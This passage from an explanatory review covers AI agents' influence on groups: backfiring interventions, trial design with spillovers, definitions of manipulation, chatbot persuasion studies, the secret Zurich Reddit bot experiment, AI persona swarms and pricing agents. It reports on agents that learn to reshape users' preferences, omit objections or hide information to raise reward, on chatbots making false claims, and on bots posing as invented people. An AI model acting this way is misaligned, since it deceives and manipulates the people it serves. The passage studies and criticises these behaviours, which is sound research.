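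These tipping points were fairly predictable from how individual agents responded to majorities of different sizes. An operator could therefore test one agent against a range of majorities before running a whole group. The operator should also test groups of the intended size, because *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that a group's bias doesn't change steadily as the group grows.

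### Can AI agents stand in for people?

Like the simulated individuals discussed earlier, groups of AI agents can't replace tests on people, partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. People in a group influence one another, but they arrive with different histories and habits. Giving the copies different personas adds some variety, but they still share their training.

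Small changes to a prompt can also change the result greatly. In Mori and Johnson's games with three agents and room for one, the resource overloaded in 25% of rounds when the prompt described the agents as cautious and in 89% when it described them as optimistic. Instructions affect people too, but a single sentence can't change everyone's personality. A simulated group's behavior may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the intervention.

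A model that can describe human behaviour may not behave that way itself. People often take turns when they prefer different options but want to coordinate. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model could predict the alternating pattern but didn't act on it. Prompting GPT-4 to think about the other player improved its coordination. GPT-4 is now old, but the gap between predicting and acting is worth checking for in newer models.

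The main advantage of AI agents is that researchers can easily repeat experiments. Shirado and Christakis's network study had 64 groups of people, while El and colleagues ran thousands of groups of agents. Researchers can also rerun the same group with one link changed, which is impossible with people because they remember the first attempt. But running a thousand groups of copies provides precise evidence about only one model and one prompt, not about varied communities. Testing several models and prompt wordings would often be more informative than running the same group again.

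*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* argues that groups of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not just as simulations of people. Studying agents for their own sake is the better reason to run most of these experiments, since agents already share work and compete for resources. For questions about people, the agents' results are hypotheses to test. For example, agents contributed less to a common pot when they had more information. It would be easy to test this in people by showing some groups each member's payments and other groups only the total.

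## Why do well-meant interventions backfire?

Interventions backfire when people respond in ways the designer didn't plan for. Offers of new links can spread defection, too many agents can break up clusters of cooperators, and a correct forecast can become wrong once people act on it. People may also resist a message, or give up a useful habit because a machine now does the job. The evidence is strongest for lost habits, mixed for resistance, and weak for agents crowding out human relationships. Harm is easy to miss because an ordinary randomised trial can show a gain even when the group as a whole is worse off.

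### When people push back

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested the common hope that hearing more from the other side would make voters less extreme. They recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in the United States who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposite side, but participants didn't know this when they accepted. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer accepted.

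Participants gave their views on ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers combined their answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative, compared with Republicans who didn't (P = 0.008). Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance (P = 0.45).

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the bot's messages correctly. This estimate assumes that the bot affected only those 53. It therefore divides roughly the same total effect among fewer people, so it is not separate evidence that reading more messages causes more resistance. The difference between the parties is also uncertain. Republicans moved away from the other side by about 0.10 points more than Democrats did, and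 a rough calculation from the published figures gives a P value of about 0.05 for this difference.

The experiment can't show why Republicans reacted as they did. They may have disliked the opposing views, but they may also have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from prominent politicians, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters.

A larger experiment on Facebook did not find the same backlash. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered people free subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. About half accepted at least one, and 17,635 participants answered the final survey about two months later. The slant of the outlets had no detectable effect on political opinions. But people offered outlets from the other side felt slightly less hostile to the opposing party than people offered like-minded ones.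 The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller on a 100-degree scale.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ways of promoting constructive or informative posts. Together these reduced the gap in feelings by about 1.5 degrees, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. One method showed people posts that contradicted stereotypes, such as liberals taking a conservative position. It had no clear effect on polarisation on its own and was one of the two methods that made people's experiences noticeably worse.

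These results limit Bail and colleagues' finding without refuting it. The later experiments used different material and found that people felt better about their opponents, whereas Bail and colleagues measured policy opinions, which can stay the same even when hostility falls. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) shows how the same intervention could work in one population and fail in another. In this model, exposure to different views brings people together if they tend to move towards the views they meet, and drives them apart if they tend to move away. A steering agent should therefore find out which way people move before it increases their exposure.

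### When help replaces a habit

Drivers who meet on a narrow road often take turns giving way. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how driver assistance affects this habit. Pairs of people remotely drove small robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road for ten rounds. Each player earned up to $1.50 a round, depending on how quickly they reached the other end. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

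Suppose two drivers meet. A driver who gives way gets 6, whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight through gets 10 if the other gives way, but if neither gives way, they crash and get nothing. Drivers who take turns giving way average 8.

The researchers tested two kinds of assistance. Automatic braking stopped the car once when it came close to the other car. This gave the drivers time to think, but one of them still had to give way. Automatic steering swerved both cars off the road at the last moment if neither driver had moved aside.

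Automatic steering changes the drivers' incentives and can turn the game into a social dilemma. If the late swerve lowers each driver's payoff by only 3, two drivers who both go straight get 7 each instead of crashing. Going straight is then the better choice whatever the other driver does, because it earns 7 rather than 6 if the other goes straight, and 10 rather than 6 if the other gives way. Both drivers therefore go straight and get 7, although they could average 8 by taking turns giving way.

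In half of the main experiment's 120 pairs, drivers could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking preserved turn-taking and may have increased it slightly, while automatic steering eliminated it. Drivers with automatic steering also approached faster and rarely exchanged messages. Incentives may not fully explain this. When cars had both systems, the automatic swerve left drivers worse off than giving way voluntarily, so taking turns was again the best plan, but messages no longer encouraged it. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people had stopped seeing the road as a shared problem.

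The steering assistance did, however, reduce crashes, and among pairs who could send messages, it raised average earnings from 55.8 to 65.4 cents a round. Taking turns would have been better in theory, but most unassisted pairs didn't manage it consistently. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference in earnings as a 14.7% "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the drivers didn't choose their condition, so the difference doesn't show that anyone would choose to pay it. The assistance backfired only if the habit of reciprocating has value that the earnings don't measure, for example because people need it when they meet a driver without the system.

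The habit may also be slow to appear after the assistance ends. In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched automatic steering off after five rounds, and drivers did not become significantly more willing to give way. Another 15 pairs began without assistance, and those drivers quickly became less willing to give way once the researchers switched it on. This contrast is suggestive, but the groups were small, and the pairs who lost the assistance had only five rounds to recover. They had also never driven without it, so they had no earlier habit to return to. A better test would let pairs establish turn-taking, add the assistance, and then remove it.

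The main result held up in a follow-up with 120 pairs. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* that no pair with automatic steering took turns, whether they drove robot cars or virtual ones. A good rule of thumb for an agent steering a group is therefore to give people time or information and leave the decision to them when the group depends on how they make it.

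### When agents take up attention

An agent that joins a conversation might weaken a group just by taking attention that members would otherwise give one another. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) looked for signs of this among Twitter users involved in the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. Nobody designed these bots to help the activists, so the study applies to well-meant agents only by analogy.

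The researchers mapped who reposted whom on 7–8 June, at the height of the protests, and again on 1–2 September. They classified about 55% of the 92,078 most connected accounts as bots. They measured cohesion among the humans by how many of a person's contacts were linked to one another and by how many of the possible links within a community existed. By both measures, groups with more bot contact in June tended to have lost more cohesion by September.

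This study is observational, so the researchers recorded bot contact but did not assign it. It can show that the contact came before the loss of cohesion, and that the two go together even among groups that are similar on the traits measured, but it can't rule out a cause the researchers didn't measure. For example, a community that formed during a burst of publicity might attract many bots and also fall apart quickly once the publicity ended, even if the bots had no effect.

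The result for individuals is more fragile than the result for communities. Once Li and colleagues accounted for how closely a person's contacts were linked before the protests, the association for individuals shrank by 90% and was no longer statistically significant. It became narrowly significant again when they also accounted for details such as account age.

Li and colleagues also report that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. This pattern was clear for individuals in the main analysis but not statistically significant for communities, or for individuals when the September data included only reposts about the movement. The researchers suggest bots made conversation less rewarding, but did not measure attention or how rewarding people found the conversation. A more convincing test would compare similar communities before and after a platform removed bots from some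 of them for unrelated reasons.

Bots in open-source software seem to have had the opposite effect. These bots do narrow jobs such as updating components or merging approved changes. In *When Bots Join the Team*, Shi and Gong (2026) followed 2,991 projects for two years before and after each began using its first bot regularly. They measured how consistently the same people contributed from month to month, excluding bots, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rose from 0.22 in the year before to 0.40 in the year after. Chains of people overwriting one another's recent work became about 64% less common.

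This evidence is no better at establishing cause, because there was no comparison group and conflict had been rising before projects added the bots. Projects may have added a bot when things were unusually bad, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. About 600 projects have no conflict rate for the year before, compared with about 120 for the year after, apparently because nobody was contributing. Part of the rise in repeated collaboration may therefore have come from inactive projects becoming active.

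Shi and Gong argue that the changes were too abrupt to be gradual maturing, since they came in the month each project adopted its bot. That is reasonable, but a project might reorganise in other ways in the same month. Shi and Gong also cite an earlier study in which code-reviewing bots reduced discussion among people while speeding up their work, so less conversation does not always mean a weaker group. If the contrast with the protest bots is real, a likely reason is that people can more easily work around a bot with a known name and a predictable job than one that competes for a place in the conversation.

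### How a trial can report a gain when everyone has lost

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers give an intervention to some people and compare them with others who don't receive it. This works if the comparison group shows what would have happened without the intervention. Spillovers break that assumption because they change the comparison group's outcomes too.

Suppose an app starts sending some commuters along a shortcut that rejoins the main road at a busy junction. A few extra cars at the junction do no harm, but many delay everyone.

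| Share of drivers with the app | Time with the app | Time without the app | Average for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 26 minutes | 30 minutes | 29.8 minutes |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 36 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 100% | 38 minutes | – | 38 minutes |

If a trial gives the app to half of the drivers, their journeys take 32 minutes and everyone else's take 36, up from 30 for both groups. The trial will find that the app saves four minutes, even though everyone's journey is slower than before. Recruiting more drivers would only make this misleading estimate more precise. Drivers with the app would also see no reason to complain, since deleting it would make their journeys even slower.

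A small trial is misleading about a full release for a different reason. With 5% of drivers using the app, the comparison group is unaffected and the gain is real, but a full release would add eight minutes to every journey.

The social media experiments also leave this question open. Stray and colleagues' participants were a tiny fraction of the platforms' users, so they probably had little effect on one another. The experiment therefore measures what happens when one person's feed changes and almost everyone else's stays the same. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show the effect of changing every feed. They expect that effect to be more favourable, because less polarised users share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but creators might also learn to exploit the ranking.

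### Testing whole groups

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups to each condition. In the example, researchers would give the app to every driver in some randomly chosen towns and to nobody in others. They would then compare 38 minutes with 30 and see the harm. Shirado and colleagues did this with the smallest possible groups, pairs of drivers, and always gave both drivers the same assistance.

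The main cost is that people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. With m people in each group, a trial of N people is about as informative as an individually randomised trial of this many people:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups rather than within them. Take 20 towns with 100 drivers each. If ρ is 0.05, the 2,000 drivers provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. Recruiting 1,000 drivers per town would raise this only to about 393, and with only 20 towns, no number of drivers could raise it above 400. To do better, the researchers would need more towns, which is expensive.

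The groups must also be fairly separate. Towns make poor groups if many people commute between them, and a large social network may have no clean boundaries. Using larger groups keeps more of the spillovers within each group but leaves fewer groups to compare.

Comparing only full coverage with none also leaves the cause of the harm unclear. Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people who receive the intervention, as Airoldi and Christakis did in Honduran villages. If they tested 5%, 50% and 100% coverage in different towns, they would find that the app is useful until too many people have it, so the operator could limit its use instead of abandoning it. But each extra level leaves fewer towns for the others.

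### Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

In a staged release, every group eventually receives the intervention, but in a random order. Groups still waiting are compared with those that have started. Staging the release limits the damage if something goes wrong, and people often accept it more easily than a trial in which some groups never benefit. Shi and Gong say the priority for their own research is a similar comparison between projects that adopted bots earlier and later. Randomizing the order would give stronger evidence, because projects choose when to adopt a bot and may do so during a crisis.

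Staging delays a helpful intervention for the groups at the end of the queue. Once every group has started, there is also no group left to compare against, so staging can miss harm that takes longer to develop. The choice of stages affects how soon harm shows up. Releasing the app to 5% of drivers in every town would look safe at first, while releasing it to every driver in one town would expose the congestion immediately, but that town would have to endure it.

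A stopping rule states in advance what result would end the trial and who has the authority to end it. For example, the app's operator might agree to withdraw it if the average journey, counting drivers without the app, took over two minutes longer than in the comparison towns. Without a stopping rule, an operator that has invested in the app may keep finding reasons to continue the trial.

Frequent checks catch harm sooner but also cause false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A stricter threshold reduces this risk, but it lets real harm continue for longer. Stopping a trial early because results look good can also overstate the benefit, since a trial is most likely to stop when chance has inflated the results.

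The rule also has to track the right outcomes. In the driving experiment, crashes fell and earnings rose while turn-taking disappeared, so a rule based only on crashes and earnings would have let the steering assistance continue. Switching an agent off also may not restore what the group had before. If an intervention might change a habit, the first stage should be small enough that the operator could accept the change becoming permanent.

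## When does influence become manipulation?

Influence becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Concealment is a useful warning sign, but some hidden influence is harmless and some open influence is manipulative. An agent can learn to manipulate people without being asked to if its reward depends on what they say, want or see. Chatbots can now change opinions in a single conversation better than expert human persuaders. But these changes fade, and an eight-week test of secret persuasion found almost no effect.

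### Five tests and three cases

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review how researchers and philosophers have defined manipulation. The philosopher Susser and his colleagues, whom they quote, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their "decision-making vulnerabilities". Another philosopher, Noggle, sorts the main accounts into bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. These definitions contain five tests, which can disagree:

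- **Hidden influence:** is the person unaware of how the agent is trying to change what they do, believe or want?
- **Bypassed reasoning:** does the influence work without the person weighing it up?
- **Exploited weakness:** does it depend on a vulnerability, such as loneliness or fear?
- **Intent:** is the influence part of a plan?
- **Harm:** does the person end up worse off than they would have been?

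The table applies them to three cases. A disclosed bot offers a player a link to someone else, an undisclosed bot helps a group solve the colour-matching game, and a chatbot tailors its arguments to the person it is talking to.

| Test | Disclosed bot that offers a link | Undisclosed bot that helps | Chatbot that tailors arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if the player also knows its purpose | Yes | Yes, if the person doesn't know it is trying to persuade them |
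| Bypassed reasoning | No, the player decides | No, neighbours respond to its real colour | Not if it gives reasons they can check |
| Exploited weakness | No | No | Yes, if it targets something like loneliness |
| Intent | Yes, the designer's | Yes, the designer's | Yes, the operator's |
| Harm | Only if the new neighbour exploits them | No, the group earns more | Depends on where the arguments lead |

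Intent is the only test that all three cases meet, so it can't separate manipulation from ordinary help. A maths tutor also plans to change what students believe. But if we ignore intent, an agent that misled someone once by accident would count as a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues describe a middle position, from the philosopher Baron, in which a manipulator only has to pursue an aim and be reckless about how they do it. This suits AI systems well, because an operator that rewards an agent for keeping people online, and never checks how it does so, is reckless in this sense. Whether manipulation requires intent also matters in law, since *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a ban on manipulative techniques used "purposefully".

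The most popular test for manipulation is whether the influence is hidden, but some cases don't fit it. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. A companion chatbot that openly tries to keep people talking might plead with a lonely user who wants to leave. The user knows what it is doing and can still leave, so this isn't coercion, but it exploits their loneliness. The colour-game bot is the reverse case, because it hides that it is a bot, but its neighbours respond to a real colour for their own good reasons.

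What the agent hides also matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective they can't see. A bot clearly labelled as a bot would still meet that definition if it secretly offered links only to people likely to buy a subscription.

Harm is a poor requirement for manipulation, especially for a steering agent. If manipulation had to be harmful, an agent could deceive people whenever it expected a good result, and a steering agent always expects one. Whether the influence bypasses people's reasoning is a better test, but its boundaries are unclear. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets appeal to emotion and add no new information, yet few people would call them manipulative. True statements can also mislead, as when someone mentions several recent crashes to stop a friend from flying.

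An operator can test for manipulation by asking whether the influence would still work if people knew about it and its purpose. The colour-game bots probably pass, since groups still did well when the bots were labelled. This test doesn't catch the pleading chatbot, so the operator should also ask whether the agent succeeds mainly with people who are lonely, tired or poorly informed.

### Manipulation without a manipulative goal

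An agent trained by reward learns whatever raises the reward, including behavior its designers never considered. Suppose an app shows Maya one video a week and receives her rating as its reward. She gives documentaries 6 out of 10 and angry debate clips 4. But each debate clip she watches makes her enjoy the next one more, so her rating for them rises by 1 each time until it reaches 9.

| What the app shows | Total reward after 4 weeks | Total reward after 10 weeks | Value of the 10 weeks by Maya's original tastes |
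|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 24 | 60 | 60 |
| Angry clips | 22 | 75 | 40 |

An app that plans four weeks ahead shows Maya documentaries, but one that plans ten weeks ahead shows her the clips, because it earns more by changing what she wants than by giving her what she wants now. Her ratings are honest throughout, so the operator would see only a satisfied user.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that planning further ahead gives a system more time to change its users. Some platforms have considered optimising for long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, which would create this risk. Real recommenders may already have learned simple ways of changing users. Companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their systems had been promoting them, although supply and demand could also explain why such posts spread.

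One remedy is to make the agent plan as if its choices couldn't affect people's tastes. Maya's app would then compare 6 with 4 and stay with documentaries. But the same restriction would stop a maths tutor from planning to make students enjoy maths. Another remedy is to compare a person's tastes with what they would have become without the system. Someone then has to decide what "without the system" means, which could be random videos, a competitor's app or no app at all.

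Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people which preferences they would like to have, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. This is probably the fairest approach, but a company that earns money from their time has a reason to ignore their answers.

An agent can also gain by changing what people see. Suppose it summarises a discussion for ten residents and earns one point for each person who says they agree with the final plan. Six already agree. Improving the plan would win over two of the four critics, for a total of 8 points. Leaving the objections out of the summary would make three critics think they were alone and give in, for 9 points, so the agent would learn to leave the objections out.

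### When a loyal assistant hides information

Giving the agent the right goal does not fully solve this problem. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied an assistant that shares the goal of the person it helps. Only the person knows exactly what that goal is, and each may see things that the other can't. The researchers say the assistant interferes if it gives the person less information than it could have given with an otherwise equivalent action. They found three reasons why a loyal assistant might do this:

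- **To pass on what it knows.** A person must choose among ten versions of a program without knowing which ones work with their other software. The assistant knows but can't tell them, so it hides the incompatible versions.
- **To learn what the person wants.** A person is choosing between two similar computers. The assistant makes one look like a different type, because the choice will then reveal a preference that it needs to know for a later decision.
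- **To prevent mistakes.** A person may choose better from a short summary than from a long manual.

The last and least obvious reason is that people in the model make more mistakes when the options look close in value. Suppose one setting is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The manual gives the exact values, and people pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is only 1. The summary identifies only the better setting, which therefore looks worth 4 on average. As a result, people average about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

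Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely, though they warn that real communication takes effort and can fail. Explaining the filter also helps, because a person who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The third reason can remain even when neither side has private information.

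These small mathematical examples show that an assistant can have good intentions and get good results while doing what most people would call deception, since the false choice between computers serves the person's own goals. They don't show how often real assistants hide things. A user can't tell from the outside whether an assistant is filtering information for their benefit or to raise its reward, so an agent that filters information should say so and let people see the full version.

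### How persuasive are chatbots?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many probably took part more than once.

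The chatbots moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change.

The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of facts, but this made the facts less reliable. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive.

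*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments during real election campaigns. According to Vargiu and Nai's commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2–3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in the United States, Canada and Poland.

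The chatbots shifted people's views of candidates much less than their views of policies, probably because people had firmer opinions about Harris and Trump than about most policies. Consistent with this, effects reached double digits when the chatbots discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

### Can people still judge what they hear?

The newest comparison with human experts, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that chatbots are more persuasive because they say more. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average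 donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

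This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, but nobody can inspect 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 15 minutes. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People were reasoning, but they couldn't tell good evidence from bad. To respect people's judgement, a steering agent should therefore make fewer claims and give people time and sources to check them.

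Telling a chatbot to be accurate also helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots that were free to lie could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote the theory, and later corrections reversed the damage. The instruction is easy for an honest operator to add, but it won't stop someone who wants to deceive people.

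Tailoring arguments to a person seems to matter less than many people fear. In the 2025 experiments, it added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better. A small average effect could also hide a large one among vulnerable people, who are the main concern under the exploited-weakness test.

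These experiments measure what chatbots can do when someone tells them to persuade. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots try it unprompted.

### Do the effects last, and does secrecy help?

Most of the effect is gone within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people in their newest experiments, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

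An effect of 1.9 points from one conversation is still impressive after so long, and hard to explain as people saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But it is far from lasting control over someone's opinions.

Persuading people secretly may be harder still. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

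This is the best evidence so far about everyday use, but it doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens an argument. The secret version could argue only when the topic came up, which may have been rare, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The experiment covered only one policy, and a chatbot that brought up the topic on its own might have had more effect. A 1-point shift could also matter in a close vote if millions of people used the same chatbot.

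The results also show why concealment shouldn't define manipulation. The secret version is more troubling because people had no chance to decide whether to listen, yet it had much less effect.

### Changing a group's view

A large effect on one person can be a small effect on a group. Suppose a chatbot moves the opinion of everyone who argues with it by 10 points, but only one voter in 20 does. The average opinion among all voters moves by half a point. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the average shift is down to 0.2 points. Chatbots arguing for the other side would cancel out part of that.

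A group can also change without anyone trying to persuade its members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly paired people and AI agents at random to describe the same abstract shape. Each player saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over 40 rounds, the group could develop a shared description, and the researchers measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were.

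| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

When few agents took part, they tended to adopt the people's way of describing the shape, but when agents made up 75% of the group, the people adopted theirs. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with mostly agents used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". An operator that measured only agreement would have rated the two kinds of group about equally, although in one of them the agents had decided what everyone agreed on.

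The agents had this influence because they started out with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, which didn't require hidden arguments or an intention to lead. When the researchers told agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

The exact percentages are unreliable. The 12.5% condition had only three agents, so it seems to have been a single group of 24, and the other conditions appear to be the same size. The statistical tests compare members of these groups or their descriptions, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between groups.

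### The Reddit experiment

The clearest real case of undisclosed persuasion in a community took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users can award a "delta" to someone whose reply changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there for about four months. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

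According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, the accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a male rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help personalise the replies. The researchers reportedly found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones (PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeats the figure).

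That figure deserves little weight. The university said the results would not be published, so outsiders can't examine the comparison. A delta also shows only that someone said a comment had changed their view, not that the change was large or lasted. Even if the figure is right, much of the effect may have come from the invented identities, in which case the result is better evidence about the persuasiveness of false testimony than about that of AI's arguments.

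The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told its 3.8 million users in April 2025. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho (2025), *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Critics objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning (Retraction Watch (2025), *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university later opened an investigation, and Reddit said it was considering legal action.

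The users had consented to persuasion by coming to the forum to have their minds changed, but not to invented victims or software that studied their profiles. A reader can judge an argument about sexual violence on its merits, but has no way to judge testimony from a person who doesn't exist. The experiment therefore fails the hidden-influence and bypassed-reasoning tests, even for users who enjoyed the discussion and came away with a better-informed opinion. The undisclosed bots in the colour game are easier to defend because the players had signed up for an experiment and the bots didn't invent a life story to win their trust.

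### Coordinated AI personas

Many false accounts working together could make an opinion look popular, which a single chatbot cannot do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could keep up convincing identities for long periods, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. Christakis, who ran the colour-game and rewiring experiments with Shirado, is one of the paper's 22 authors.

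The main danger they describe is a false consensus. Suppose a resident reads ten comments about closing a street to cars, seven in favour and three against. If one operator wrote all seven, the resident has heard from one supporter and three opponents. Each comment might be polite, accurate and open to challenge, so a test of individual messages alone would miss the deception, which is about how many people agree. A false consensus also damages the group's ability to learn, because combining many opinions improves a judgement only if those opinions are at least partly independent.

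Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible but depend on how platforms and governments respond. As a reason for doubt, they cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues believe AI could remove some of the limits of such human-run operations, since it works faster, costs less and can adjust its messages continuously.

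Sceptics such as Simon reply that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform an election on its own. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of the laboratory effects in the real world.

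The sceptics are probably right about the near-term effect on national opinion, where each person already hears many competing messages. Their evidence is weaker against the danger of false consensus. A successful secret campaign would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove much. Kalla's experiment tested one chatbot talking to one person, who had no reason to think many others agreed with it. Small communities may be more exposed than large platforms, because fewer accounts can look like a majority and a newcomer has fewer other people to compare them with.

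## What happens when agents influence markets?

Agents that trade or set prices can harm a market even when each one does what its owner intended. In experiments, pricing programs that never communicated learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. In simulations, trading programs learned to hold back, which kept prices inaccurate. In May 2010, automated trading helped turn one large sale into a crash. Better market rules can limit some of this harm, but the evidence for this comes mostly from simulations and a few crises.

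### How far does one order move the price?

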